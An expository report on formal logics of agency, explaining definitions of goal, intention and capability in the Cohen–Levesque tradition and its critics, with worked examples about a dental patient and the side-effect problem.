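# Goal, Intention and Capability as Operators in Multi-Agent Logic

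## The three definitions and the logic they are written in

Logics of agency are formal languages for describing what an agent believes, wants, plans and can do. For example, a patient wants a healthy tooth, intends to go to the dentist to have it filled, and has nothing stopping her from going. She is also sure that the drill will hurt, but she puts up with the pain without intending it. A logic of agency represents such attitudes with operators, which are symbols that form a longer sentence out of a shorter one, as "the patient believes that" does in English. The rules of the logic determine what follows from a description of the patient. Her intention to have the tooth filled and her belief that the drill will hurt should not imply that she intends to be in pain.

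Much of this work takes its idea of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* appeared in 1987. The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, gave the idea a formal shape by analysing an intention as a choice to which the agent is committed. In Toulouse, Herzig and Longin (2004), in *C&L intention revisited*, rebuilt their system as a simpler propositional logic of belief, action, time and choice, and several of their colleagues then applied logics of this kind to trust, delegation and emotion. One of the applications, by Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen (2009), in *A Logical Framework for Trust-Related Emotions*, has three short definitions side by side. An agent has a goal if, in every future she has chosen, she comes to believe that the goal obtains. She intends an action if she performs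 it in every future she has chosen. And she is capable of an action if it is not certain to fail, that is, if there is at least one way in which she could carry it out. In symbols, for an agent i, a sentence φ and an action α:

- Goal_i φ = Choice_i F Bel_i φ
- Intend_i α = Choice_i F Does_{i:α} ⊤
- Capable_i α = ¬After_{i:α} ⊥

Here ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true, ⊥ for one that is never true, and ¬ for "not". F means "now or at some later time". Bel, Choice, After and Does need more explanation, because nearly all the definitions' strengths and problems come from how these operators work.

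### Worlds, histories and actions

A possible world is a complete way things might be. A history is a possible world spread out over time, such as one in which the patient has a toothache on Monday, spends an hour in the dentist's chair on Thursday and has a quiet weekend. Bonnefon and colleagues evaluate each sentence at a history and a point of time on it. *Delegation as a communicative act*, by Longin and Nguyen, presents a companion system that uses momentary worlds instead. Each has exactly one next world, so following the steps from a given world traces out its history. The second format is convenient here because it separates what an agent does from what she could do.

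An accessibility relation links each world w to other worlds, and there is one relation for each kind of operator. B_i(w) is the set of worlds compatible with what agent i believes at w. C_i(w) is the set of worlds that i has chosen. A_{i:α}(w) contains every world that could result if i did α at w. D_{i:α}(w) contains the world that actually comes next if i is about to do α, and it is empty if she is about to do something else. The operators then have these truth conditions:

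- Bel_i φ is true at w if φ is true at every world in B_i(w).
- Choice_i φ is true at w if φ is true at every world in C_i(w).
- G φ is true at w if φ is true at w and at every later world on its history.
- F φ is true at w if φ is true at w or at some later world on its history.
- After_{i:α} φ is true at w if φ is true at every world in A_{i:α}(w).
- Does_{i:α} φ is true at w if D_{i:α}(w) contains a world and φ is true there.

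Agent i is capable of α when ¬After_{i:α} ⊥ holds, which means that α has at least one possible execution. Without the negation, After_{i:α} ⊥ requires ⊥ to be true in every world in A_{i:α}(w). No world makes ⊥ true, so the formula holds only when A_{i:α}(w) is empty, since any claim about all members of an empty set is trivially true. The set is empty when α has no possible execution. For example, a patient is not capable of having her tooth filled at a clinic that has closed down. If the clinic is open, one possible execution is enough, however unlikely.

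Does is stronger than capability. On Monday morning the patient could go to the dentist but is about to go to work, so A_{i:dentist} has a member and D_{i:dentist} has none. Longin and Nguyen require D_{i:α} to be a subset of A_{i:α}, so that whatever actually results from an action is among its possible results. An agent who is about to do something can therefore do it. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, call this principle "do implies can" and find it in all the logics they survey that treat both actual and potential action.

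The system of Bonnefon and colleagues shows why both relations are needed. It has a single linear course of events and defines After_{i:α} φ as "if i is about to do α, then φ is true at the next instant". Since ⊥ is never true, After_{i:α} ⊥ amounts to "i is not about to do α", and its negation, Capable_i α, amounts to "i is about to do α". On that reading, our patient is incapable of visiting the dentist whenever she is about to go somewhere else. The two systems use the same formula for capability, but it only captures capability in the one where After ranges over possible executions.

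### Belief

Bel is a normal operator, which means that it satisfies two rules. The first is that if φ is a logical truth, then Bel_i φ holds. The second is that if i believes both φ and "φ implies ψ", then i believes ψ, or in symbols Bel_i(φ → ψ) → (Bel_i φ → Bel_i ψ). Both rules follow from the truth condition. A logical truth is true in every world, including every world compatible with the agent's beliefs. If φ and φ → ψ are true in each of those compatible worlds, so is ψ. Choice, After and G are normal for the same reason. Does is not normal, because Does_{i:α} ⊤ is false whenever i is not about to do α, although ⊤ is a logical truth. F satisfies the first rule but not the second. For example, φ → ψ may hold today only because φ is false today, while φ comes true tomorrow and ψ never does.

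Under these two rules together, an agent believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs. This property is called logical omniscience, and every logic with these truth conditions for belief has it.

The standard logic of belief is called KD45, after its axioms. K is the rule of closure under implication given above. D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a condition on the relation B_i. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of logics of belief, desire and intention, sets out these correspondences.

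Axiom D, Bel_i φ → ¬Bel_i ¬φ, requires beliefs to be consistent, so the patient cannot believe both that the clinic is open and that it is not. The matching condition is that B_i(w) is never empty. If it were empty, no world would be compatible with the agent's beliefs, and she would vacuously believe everything, including ⊥.

Axiom 4, positive introspection, is Bel_i φ → Bel_i Bel_i φ. If the patient believes that the drill will hurt, she believes that she believes it. The axiom holds when B_i is transitive, meaning that if u is compatible with her beliefs at w, and v is compatible with her beliefs at u, then v is compatible with her beliefs at w.

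Axiom 5, negative introspection, is ¬Bel_i φ → Bel_i ¬Bel_i φ. It corresponds to the condition that B_i is Euclidean, meaning that any two worlds accessible from w are accessible from each other. Suppose the patient lacks the belief that the clinic opens on Saturdays. Then the clinic is shut on Saturdays in some world v compatible with her beliefs. Because B_i is Euclidean, v is accessible from every world u in B_i(w), so she lacks the belief at every such u and therefore believes that she lacks it. This is the more demanding of the two introspection axioms because people often fail to notice what they have never considered.

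No axiom requires beliefs to be true, so the actual world need not belong to B_i(w). The patient may be wrong about the opening hours, the drill, or even whether she has already had the treatment. This matters for the definition of a goal, which refers only to what she comes to believe.

### Choice and realism

An agent who chose futures with no regard to her beliefs would be a dreamer. Logicians therefore tie the chosen worlds to the believed ones, and there are two usual ways to do so. Under strong realism, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to Cohen and Levesque, every chosen world is one that the agent believes possible: C_i(w) lies wholly inside B_i(w). Under weak realism, which they trace to the work of Sadek, the two sets need only overlap. For the patient, who is certain that a filling always hurts, the difference looks like this:

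| Future | Does she believe it possible? | A choice that satisfies strong realism | A choice that satisfies only weak realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a filling, and it hurts | yes | chosen | chosen |
| She stays at home, and the tooth decays | yes | not chosen | not chosen |
| She gets a filling, and it does not hurt | no | not chosen | chosen |

In the last column she has included a future she considers impossible. This is consistent with weak realism as long as she has also chosen at least one future she considers possible. If she had chosen only the painless filling, she would have violated weak realism too.

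The corresponding axiom for strong realism is Bel_i φ → Choice_i φ. The chosen worlds are among the believed worlds, so whatever holds in all the believed worlds also holds in all the chosen ones. This is odd if "choice" has its ordinary sense. When the patient believes on Monday that she has a cavity, she also "chooses" that she has one. Meyer and colleagues find the principle somewhat counterintuitive, though they point out that an agent may still prefer φ to be false later. The patient can choose to have a cavity now and none by Friday. In this technical sense, an agent chooses whole courses of events, including everything in them, so Choice_i φ does not always mean that the agent wishes for φ.

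Weak realism yields only Bel_i φ → ¬Choice_i ¬φ. An agent cannot believe φ while choosing that it be false, since φ would have to be both true and false in any world shared by her belief and choice worlds. Strong realism implies weak realism if the agent has chosen at least one world, which the consistency axiom D for Choice guarantees.

The name "strong realism" has a second use, which has caused some confusion. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat worlds as trees of branching options and use the name for the condition that, for each of her goals, an agent believes she has an option through which she can achieve it. In their condition goals imply beliefs, while in Cohen and Levesque's beliefs imply choices. From here on, this report uses the name in Cohen and Levesque's sense.

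Most of the Toulouse systems also assume that agents know their own choices: Choice_i φ → Bel_i Choice_i φ, and ¬Choice_i φ → Bel_i ¬Choice_i φ. The set of chosen worlds is therefore the same at w and at every world compatible with the agent's beliefs at w. This helps to explain why Herzig and Lorini's 2009 summer-school course, *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, gives Choice the logic KD45, whereas Longin and Nguyen give it only K and D. Herzig and Lorini assume strong realism. If the patient chooses φ, she believes that she chooses φ; by strong realism she then chooses that she chooses φ, which is axiom 4 for Choice. Axiom 5 follows in the same way. Longin and Nguyen assume weak realism, which does not allow the step from belief to choice, so the introspection axioms 4 and 5 do not follow.

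### States and actions, now and later

Goal applies to a sentence and Intend to an action. Herzig and Lorini draw the same distinction between an "intention-to-be", such as the intention to be in Bordeaux, and an "intention-to-do", such as the intention to go there. They also show that intending an action can be expressed as intending to be in a state in which one has just done it. Cohen and Levesque's intention operator, in the simplified version that Meyer and colleagues present, applies to a sentence. It combines a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until she believes it is achieved or unachievable, with a belief that she will achieve it by some action of hers.

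In the short definitions, neither goal nor intention implies the other. The patient can have the goal of a sound tooth without intending any particular action. For example, she might walk to the clinic in some of her chosen futures and have a dentist visit her at home in others, with no single action that she performs in all of them. She can also intend to sit through the appointment without having the goal, if in one of her chosen futures she leaves under sedation and never learns whether the dentist finished the job. A belief about what the action will bring about usually connects the two, but the definition of Intend_i α contains no such belief.

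Intentions also differ in timing. A patient who reclines in the dentist's chair and opens her mouth has a present-directed intention, while one who makes a note to see the dentist next month has a future-directed one. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, express the difference with a single operator. If we write Choice for their Pref and F for their Eventually, the intention to act now is Choice_i Does_{i:α} ⊤, and the intention to act later is Choice_i F Does_{i:α} ⊤. F covers the present as well as the future, so anyone who intends to act now also satisfies the second formula, though the converse does not hold.

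Herzig and Lorini describe present-directed intention as the psychological cause of an immediate attempt to act, and future-directed intention as what starts planning. The formula with F does not require the chosen futures to agree on a date, so a patient who each day chooses futures in which she goes to the dentist "some time later" satisfies it even if she never goes.

### What Bratman's theory demands

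Whether this looseness is a defect depends on what one wants from a formal account of intention, and most authors in this literature use Bratman's theory as the standard. Bratman holds that desires and intentions are both pro-attitudes, attitudes that move an agent towards action. Meyer and colleagues summarise the difference by saying that a desire may influence what the agent does, whereas an intention controls it. Bratman also denies that intention reduces to belief and desire. Meyer and colleagues therefore call it surprising that Cohen and Levesque, who set out to formalise his theory, defined intention in terms of other attitudes.

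On this view, agents need intentions because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988), a paper on the design of artificial planners, treats plans as a way to limit how much further reasoning an agent has to do. This only works if the agent does not keep reopening her plans, so she tends to keep an intention once she has formed it. Once the patient has booked her appointment, she does not reconsider it each morning. She drops the intention when she has carried it out, when she comes to believe that she cannot, or when she gives up the further purpose it served. The three definitions leave out this persistence. They describe an agent at a single moment, and no axiom so far connects what she chooses on Monday with what she chooses on Tuesday. Cohen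 and Levesque added that connection with persistent goals.

Intentions also pose problems that the agent must solve by further planning. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a person who has decided in autumn to visit Paris in spring must still choose a weekend and a train and book a hotel. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman traces this role to a demand for coherence between means and ends, which requires an agent to fill in her plans with sub-plans in time to carry them out. The formula Choice_i F Does_{i:α} ⊤ does not represent means, so two patients can both satisfy it when one has arranged an afternoon off work and the other has not considered how to get to the clinic. Meyer and colleagues note the same gap in Cohen and Levesque's richer logic, which has no account of how agents refine an intention into more exact ones.

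The definitions do better with Bratman's next requirement, that intentions filter options. Someone who intends to drive to Amsterdam tomorrow has no reason to study train timetables. Bratman bases the filter on consistency. Other things being equal, an agent should be able to do everything she intends in a world where her beliefs are true. Weak realism is enough to guarantee exactly this in the formal language. If the patient intends several actions, each occurs in every future she has chosen. At least one of those futures is also compatible with her beliefs, so in that future her beliefs are true and she does everything she intends. She therefore cannot intend two actions if she believes she cannot perform both, now or ever.

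Bratman himself points out that some options are admissible even though they conflict with the agent's present beliefs. The patient may believe on Monday that she will be at her desk all Thursday, simply because she has no other plans. A Thursday appointment conflicts with this belief, but she may sensibly make one, because doing so would change the belief. The filter should exclude only options that would still conflict with her beliefs after she adopted them. Identifying those options requires an account of how beliefs change when intentions do, which a logic of one moment cannot provide.

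### The side-effect problem

Finally, an agent need not intend everything that she foresees as a result of what she intends. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a dental patient may believe it inevitable that pain always accompanies a filling, and have the filling as a goal and an intention, without having the pain as either. Even if she is certain of the pain, her expectation does not play the roles that Bratman assigns to intentions. She does not look for ways to make sure that the treatment hurts, or reject an anaesthetic as incompatible with her plans. If the dentist turns out to have a painless drill, she does not try to get the pain some other way.

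A logic has the side-effect problem if it makes agents intend the foreseen consequences that they merely accept. For intentions that apply to sentences, the offending principle is

Bel_i(φ → ψ) → (Intend_i φ → Intend_i ψ).

If φ is "the tooth has a filling" and ψ is "the patient has been in pain", the principle implies that the patient intends her own pain. Meyer and colleagues describe the failure of this principle as crucial both for Bratman and for Cohen and Levesque. One stated aim of Cohen and Levesque's 1990 article is to show how agents can avoid intending all the side effects they foresee. Herzig and Lorini also reject a more cautious version, in which the agent believes φ → ψ from now on, not only now. Holding her belief about the drill for longer makes the patient foresee the pain more firmly, but it doesn't make her intend it.

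The definition of Intend_i α applies to actions, and pain is not an action, but a similar problem arises for actions. Suppose the patient can get her filling only by taking the last free appointment of the week, and she believes with certainty that she will keep another patient out by taking it. Keeping someone out is something she does. An adequate account must let her intend the visit without intending to keep the other patient out, just as it must let her have the goal of a filled tooth without the goal of pain.

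## 1987–1990: Cohen and Levesque define intention by choice and persistence

The short definitions of goal and intention let an agent freely change her choices, and they do not explain why a foreseen side effect should not count as something she wants. Cohen and Levesque had tried to address both problems with persistence. On their account, an agent who intends something keeps choosing it until she has a good reason to stop, but she drops a side effect as soon as she no longer expects it. *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1987) presented the theory in six pages, and their 1990 article develops it over nearly fifty.

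### Why they reduced intention

Bratman denied that intention reduces to belief and desire. Cohen and Levesque reduce it to belief, choice, time and action, but choice is not the same as desire. Meyer and colleagues describe this notion of choice as a desire that the agent has filtered through her beliefs about what is realisable. The patient may desire both to have a sound tooth and never to hear a drill again, even if she is sure she can't have both. She cannot choose both, because under strong realism everything she chooses comes true together in some future she believes possible.

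The primitive operator, Choice, therefore already captures part of the difference between intention and desire. Cohen and Levesque add the stability of intentions separately, as a condition on how an agent's choices develop over time. This makes their reduction less of a break with Bratman than it first appears. But Choice also covers everything the agent thinks inevitable, so the distinction between what she intends and what she merely expects has to come mostly from the condition on time.

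They also had a technical reason for defining intention. Creel (2005), whose thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* defends and amends their theory, considers it an advantage that they need no separate operator for intention, since each primitive operator makes a logic of this kind much more complicated. A definition can also be tested more strictly than an axiom, because the properties that Bratman ascribes to intention must follow from the definition, and one can check whether they do. Rao and Georgeff soon made intention a primitive operator instead, with the same status as belief and desire.

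### Building up the definition

Meyer and colleagues give the first two steps in a slightly simplified form:

- AGoal_i φ = Choice_i F φ ∧ Bel_i ¬φ
- PGoal_i φ = AGoal_i φ ∧ (AGoal_i φ U (Bel_i φ ∨ Bel_i G ¬φ))

AGoal stands for an achievement goal. Let φ be "the tooth has a filling". The patient has φ as an achievement goal on Monday because she believes that the tooth has no filling, and it eventually has one in every future she has chosen. A patient who only wants her healthy teeth to stay healthy has no achievement goal, because she believes that they are already healthy.

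This is a weak condition. If she believes on Monday that Thursday will come, then under strong realism she also chooses that it will come. Since she believes that it is not Thursday yet, the arrival of Thursday is one of her achievement goals.

PGoal stands for a persistent goal and U for "until", so A U B means that A stays true up to a moment at which B is true. The patient has the persistent goal of a filling if she keeps the achievement goal until she believes that she has the filling or that she never will. If the power fails at the clinic on Thursday morning, the tooth still has no filling and she still thinks that she can get one, so she must keep choosing futures in which she does. The definition thus captures Bratman's observation that agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed and try again if they don't.

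In the slightly different 1990 wording that Creel reproduces, if the agent ever stops choosing that φ come true later, she must by then have believed φ or believed that φ will never be true. The two versions give different results when she is unsure. Suppose she wakes from sedation with no idea whether the dentist has finished. She no longer believes that the tooth is without a filling, so AGoal_i φ is false, but neither of the permitted reasons for stopping applies. On the simplified definition, she therefore never had the persistent goal at all. The 1990 wording also requires her to believe that the tooth has no filling, so she does not have the persistent goal while she is unsure. But she can still have had it before the sedation, provided that in all her chosen worlds the dentist has yet to finish, because then she has not stopped choosing that the filling come later. Herzig and Longin's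 later definition, which makes a goal the choice of a future belief, was partly a response to this difficulty.

In both versions, persistence depends on what actually happens later. If the patient loses interest on Wednesday, she did not have the persistent goal on Monday, even if she could not have discovered this on Monday by examining her own mind. Creel accepts that agents can therefore be mistaken about their own commitments. Meyer and colleagues say that agents who know their own choices also know their own persistent goals and intentions, but this does not follow from their conditions, which guarantee that the patient knows what she chooses now but not how long she will go on choosing it. In the theory's defence, Creel points out that Cohen and Levesque offered it as a specification for designers of artificial agents and did not mean agents to use it to reason about their own states.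 A designer can require a system to persist without giving it any beliefs about its own persistence.

Not every persistent goal is an intention. The patient might have the persistent goal that her brother's tooth gets a filling, and leave the whole business to him. Cohen and Levesque therefore require that she achieve the goal by acting, and they give separate definitions for actions and for states. Rewritten with the operators used so far, the intention to do α is

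Intend_i α = PGoal_i Done_i((Bel_i Does_{i:α} ⊤)?; α).

Done_i means that i has just carried out the sequence in the brackets, and the semicolon means "and then". The question mark stands for a check that takes no time and succeeds only if the sentence before it is true. The patient who intends to visit the dentist has the persistent goal of having visited the dentist just after believing that she was about to do so. The belief rules out fulfilling the intention by mistake. If she walks into the dental clinic thinking it is the optician next door, she has gone to the dentist but hasn't carried out her intention.

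The intention to bring about a state needs more, because there may be several ways to do it and she may not yet have settled on one:

Intend_i φ = PGoal_i ∃ε Done_i((Bel_i ∃ε′ Does_{i:ε′} φ ∧ ¬Choice_i ¬Does_{i:ε} φ)?; ε; φ?).

Here ε and ε′ are courses of action. The agent has the persistent goal of having brought about φ through some course of action ε. Just before starting ε, she must have believed that she was about to do something that would lead to φ, and she must not have chosen that ε fail to lead to it. Suppose the patient wants a bad tooth out, but falls on the clinic's steps on her way in and knocks it out. She believed that she was about to do something that would rid her of the tooth. But none of her chosen futures contained the fall, so she had chosen that the fall not happen, and the accident does not fulfil her intention.

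Meyer and colleagues replace all of this with a shorter condition, Intend_i φ = PGoal_i φ ∧ Bel_i F ∃α Does_{i:α} φ. The agent has the persistent goal that φ and believes that she will at some time do something after which φ is true. This form is easier to work with, and most of what follows uses it, but it isn't equivalent to the original. It no longer excludes the accident on the steps. It also requires the patient to believe now that she will succeed, whereas in the 1990 definition the belief that a course of action will work appears only inside the goal, as something she must have when she starts to act. In the book chapter *Intentions*, Singh agrees with Bratman that someone can intend a thing without believing that it will happen, as long as she doesn't believe that it won't.

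### When an agent may give up

The two conditions for dropping a persistent goal address a problem that the computer scientist Drew McDermott posed in 1982. Little Nell is tied to the railway tracks, and Dudley plans to rescue her. He trusts his plan, so he concludes that Nell will be safe. It seems pointless to pursue something that will happen anyway, so he drops the plan, which was his only reason for thinking that she would be safe.

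Cohen and Levesque block this reasoning by putting the first exit in the present tense. It lets an agent stop when she believes φ, but Dudley believes only F φ, that Nell will be safe, and she isn't safe yet. Strong realism also blocks the reasoning. If Dudley believes that Nell will be safe, he also chooses that she will be, so he keeps that choice as long as he holds the belief.

Yet a person should sometimes give up an intention because the result will come about another way. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a student returns to his dormitory late at night without his key and plans to climb over the wall, but another student arrives and opens the door before he starts. He hasn't climbed the wall and still could, so under the two exits he would have to keep that goal. The patient is in the same position if her sister, a dentist, offers to do the filling at the patient's home on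 Wednesday. She hasn't gone to the clinic and still could, but she no longer needs to.

For such cases Cohen and Levesque allow a third exit, an unspecified condition χ:

PGoal_i φ = AGoal_i φ ∧ (AGoal_i φ U (Bel_i φ ∨ Bel_i G ¬φ ∨ χ)).

For the student, χ is that someone has opened the door. In general, it stands for the loss of the agent's reason for adopting the goal, which is Bratman's third ground for abandoning an intention. Meyer and colleagues leave the condition out of their version because it is so general that one can prove hardly anything with it beyond particular cases.

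The generality also causes a worse problem. Suppose φ is "Dudley has rescued Nell" and χ is "Dudley believes that Nell will be safe". Then Dudley may abandon the rescue as soon as he trusts his plan, and McDermott's problem recurs. The condition χ should mean that Nell would be safe even if Dudley did nothing, but this is hard to express in a logic where each world has one actual future. We can write that Dudley believes "if I never act, Nell will be safe", but if he is certain he will act, he believes this trivially, because its first half is false in every world he considers possible. The formula therefore fails for the confident planner, the case it is meant for, who would have to consider what would happen in situations he is sure will not arise.

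Singh (1991) objects in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that the exits are also too narrow. Joe intends to go to Mars, and then realises that he does not want to suffer through the training. He hasn't been to Mars and doesn't think it impossible. He also still has his reason for going, which is that he would like the history books to mention him as a pioneer of interplanetary travel. Singh argues that even with the third exit, Joe must keep his intention. A defender could reply that χ may be anything, including "Joe no longer thinks the trip worth the training". But with a χ of that kind, an agent may abandon a goal whenever she decides it is not worth the trouble.

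Singh considers this solution and thinks it leaves the theory empty. If both of the original conditions for dropping an intention are relaxed, an agent may stop when the result would come about without much effort from her, or when the attempt would take too much effort. The rule then amounts to "intend something as long as it is useful to do so", and an agent who follows it has to keep checking whether her intentions are still useful, which intentions were supposed to make unnecessary.

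The original exit conditions are not vacuous in this sense, since an agent can notice that she has a filling without weighing any costs, but they are too strict for Joe. The criticism is best read as a dilemma, in which strict conditions make agents stubborn and loose ones make them deliberate all the time. Singh's solution is to give each commitment a size, which the agent sets when she adopts the intention, according to how much she expects to gain from it. She reconsiders only after she has spent well over that amount of effort, or has tried every means she knows of whose cost and risk are low enough. In *Intentions* he doubts that any purely qualitative rule could settle how long an agent should persist, and Joe's case supports him, because Joe has discovered a cost.

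### The argument about side effects

Persistence was also meant to keep intentions from spreading to side effects, which choice alone cannot do. Let ψ be "the drill has hurt her", and suppose the patient believes that, now and at all later times, if the tooth has a filling then the drill has hurt her (Bel_i G(φ → ψ)). By strong realism she also chooses G(φ → ψ). So if every chosen future contains a filling, every chosen future also contains the pain. In symbols, Choice_i F φ and Bel_i G(φ → ψ) together imply Choice_i F ψ.

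So she chooses the pain, but Cohen and Levesque argue that she need not have it as a persistent goal. She chooses it only because she believes the filling will hurt, and that belief may change. If she reads on Wednesday about a painless drill, she can stop choosing the pain and still choose the filling. She has then dropped the pain without believing that the drill has already hurt her or that it never could. Those are the only permitted reasons for dropping a persistent goal, so the pain was never one.

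Creel lists several principles that fail for persistent goals, including closure under believed implication. An agent can have a persistent goal that φ without a persistent goal that ψ, even if she always believes that φ always implies ψ, and even if ψ follows logically from φ. Persistent goals also cannot always be split or combined across "and". A patient can have the persistent goal of "a filled tooth and a paid bill" without the persistent goal of a paid bill, because she may have paid in advance. She can have the two goals separately without the joint one, because she may choose futures in which the filling has fallen out by the time she pays. Closure does hold under logical equivalence, so if φ and φ′ are true in exactly the same worlds, a persistent goal that φ is also a persistent goal that φ′.

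Creel also reports that Cohen and Levesque admit the solution is imperfect. One can work out where it breaks down by asking how closure can fail when the linking belief never changes.

It can fail because she already believes ψ. If the treatment takes two visits and the drill hurt her at the first, the pain is no longer something to be achieved. It can also fail because she gives up on φ. Suppose the dentist tells her that the tooth can't be filled and has to come out. She stops choosing the filling, which she now believes impossible, and so also stops choosing the pain of the drill. But she doesn't believe the pain is impossible, since another tooth may need work one day, so she has again dropped it without a permitted reason.

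In the ordinary case, however, the drill has not hurt her yet, and she always knows whether it has. She never doubts that having the filling involves this pain, and until she has the filling, she continues to believe that she can have it. As long as she chooses the filling, she also chooses the pain. She does not stop choosing the filling until she believes she has it, and by then she also believes the drill has hurt her, which is a permitted reason to stop choosing the pain. The pain therefore meets every condition in the definition of a persistent goal.

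In an example of Bratman's that Singh discusses in *Intentions*, a bomber intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes that the explosion will also destroy the school next to it. He has no reason to expect this belief to change. If it doesn't, and the raid goes ahead as planned, the destruction of the school is one of his persistent goals, although Bratman holds that he does not intend it.

Moreover, two patients can be exactly alike on Monday, with the same beliefs and choices, and still differ in whether pain is a persistent goal of theirs, because one will read about the painless drill on Wednesday and the other won't. Whether someone intends to be in pain should not depend on what she happens to read two days later. The informal argument is about what a patient would do if her belief changed, which is the same for both patients, but the formula is about what she actually goes on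 to do. To express the argument, the definition would have to cover how her choices would change under beliefs she never comes to hold.

The third exit makes things worse. Let χ be "she no longer wants the filling, or no longer believes that it will hurt". The patient who reads about the painless drill now has a permitted reason to drop the goal of being in pain, so it was a persistent goal relative to χ after all. The definition would have to restrict what χ may be. The natural restriction is that χ must concern the agent's reason for having the goal, but this presupposes that we can already tell a goal from a side effect.

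The test of persistence also fails to separate side effects from means. In *Intentions*, Singh holds that an agent who intends φ need not intend what she believes φ will cause, but should intend whatever she believes is a necessary means to φ. The patient who believes that she can get a filling only by going to the clinic ought to intend to go. Yet if she learned that her sister could do it at home, she would drop the trip as readily as she would drop the pain. She holds on to each only because a belief ties it to the filling. If the possibility that her beliefs will change exempts her from having the pain as a goal, it also exempts her from having the trip as a goal. In their 2007 article *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, which has the same title as the thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger concede that some of the side-effect problem remains in both the original theory and their own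 revision.

### Results without causes

Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent forever keeps the goal that something come true later. They use this assumption to derive a theorem they call "From persistence to eventualities". Suppose the patient has the persistent goal of a filling, is never wrong when she believes she has the filling, and never comes to believe she won't get it. By the assumption, she eventually gives up the goal. Before that, she must have believed either that she had the filling or that she never would. She never believes the second, so she must have believed she had the filling, and since she is never wrong about this, she had it.

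In a 1992 article that Creel summarises, Singh applies the theorem to Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor. Singh can have the persistent goal that Kohl stand on the summit of Mount Everest, always be right when he believes that Kohl is there, and never believe that Kohl will not make it. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if Singh does nothing to bring this about and Kohl does not know of the goal.

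Singh's goal does not move Kohl up the mountain. If Kohl never gets there, one of the theorem's assumptions is false: Singh gives up hope, wrongly believes that Kohl has arrived, or loses interest, which means the goal was never persistent. The reasoning is sound, but the theorem's fault is that it concludes that an agent's commitment will be fulfilled by considering only her beliefs and choices, without mentioning anything she does.

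The definition of intention requires the result to be true after the action, but not because of it. Creel notes that the semantics contains no causal links between actions and what is true later, only sentences that are true at some times and false at others. For example, the patient might get up early and expect to finish her breakfast just before sunrise. She believes that the sun isn't up yet and that it will be, so by strong realism she chooses that it will be, and the sunrise is an achievement goal. She will keep choosing it until she sees the sun, so it is a persistent goal. She also believes that she will finish her breakfast, after which the sun will be up. By the short definition, she therefore intends the sunrise. The longer definition gives the same result, because she also satisfies the conditions it adds about what she believes and chooses before she acts.

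The same gap affects a repair that Sadek and Bretier proposed for the opposite problem. Meyer and colleagues report their complaint that Cohen and Levesque ask too much of an agent who relies on others. The dental patient is a good example. She books an appointment, and three days later the dentist fills the tooth. No action of hers is such that, as soon as she has done it, the tooth has a filling, except perhaps that she keeps her mouth open for one more second. Sadek and Bretier therefore let the result come later:

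Intend_i φ = PGoal_i φ ∧ Choice_i F ∃α Does_{i:α} F φ.

Now the booking is enough, because the filling eventually follows it. The patient also no longer has to believe she will succeed, since the second condition is about what she chooses. But because the definition does not require causation, the extra F admits nearly any action. Breakfast no longer has to end just before sunrise, and if she brushes her teeth on Monday night, she does something that Thursday's sunrise follows. The definition does not distinguish a call that leads a dentist to act from one that only comes before something the dentist was going to do anyway.

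Sadek and Bretier also considered a stronger definition, on which the agent is committed to do all she can:

Intend_i φ = PGoal_i φ ∧ Choice_i ∀α(Bel_i Does_{i:α} F φ → Choice_i F Does_{i:α} ⊤).

The idea is that whenever the agent believes an action would lead to φ, she chooses to do it at some time. Herzig and Longin rejected this as too strong, because it commits an agent to illegal and ruinously expensive means as well as reasonable ones. Meyer and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to spend a weekend in Paris and finds that the trains are on strike. If stealing a car is the only way to get there, he is committed to stealing one. The patient would have to go to her own dentist, the hospital and every private clinic within reach, since she believes each visit would get her a filling.

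The objection depends on reading the formula as Sadek and Bretier intended. Taken literally, Bel_i Does_{i:α} F φ means that the agent believes she is actually about to do α and that φ will follow. Under strong realism, an agent who believes she is about to do α also chooses to do it, so the second half of the definition is always true. Committing her to every means, or to every acceptable means, requires an operator for what would happen if she did α, which a logic of actual actions does not have.

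### Creel's amendments

Singh's 1992 article raised two further problems, both with the definition of intending an action. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger set out to solve them, along with the case of Kohl, while keeping Cohen and Levesque's notion of a persistent goal.

Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, nobody can intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose a patient has just rinsed her mouth on purpose, and her dentist asks her to rinse again. To intend this, she needs the persistent goal of having just rinsed after believing that she was about to, and a persistent goal requires her to believe that its object is false. But its object is already true, and Cohen and Levesque assume that agents know which elementary actions they have just done. She therefore can't believe it is false, so she can't intend the second rinse.

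The other problem arises for an agent with two intentions at once. If α is a sequence of steps, the definition requires the agent to believe, before the first step, that she is about to do the whole sequence. Suppose the patient intends to get through her appointment and to phone her sister whenever the wait allows. She doesn't know where the call will fall among the other steps, so she never has the required belief about the whole sequence. Even if she gets everything done, she won't have done it in the way the definition requires.

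Creel and colleagues solve the second problem by separating weak from strong intention. An agent weakly intends φ if she has the persistent goal of having brought φ about by some action, whether or not she has a plan. She strongly intends φ if she also believes that she is about to do something that will bring it about. Weak intentions concern the future, so the patient can hold several at once and fit their steps together as she goes. She needs a definite plan only when she acts. Strong intention leaves no room for doubt, so a patient who is already in the chair but thinks there is a small chance of a power cut does not strongly intend to have her tooth filled.

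To handle repeated actions, they propose that an agent never intends an action for its own sake, only for an expected outcome. A lumberjack who swings his axe twice wants a deeper cut the second time. Someone who rings an alarm again wants to warn the people within earshot now, who may not be the same people as a second ago. The patient rinses the second time to remove what the first rinse left behind. Intending α thus becomes the persistent goal of having done α with outcome s, for some s. Creel admits in the thesis that this does not help an agent who wants the same outcome from the same action twice in a row, but argues that agents who follow a plan will always be able to describe the second outcome as a new one.

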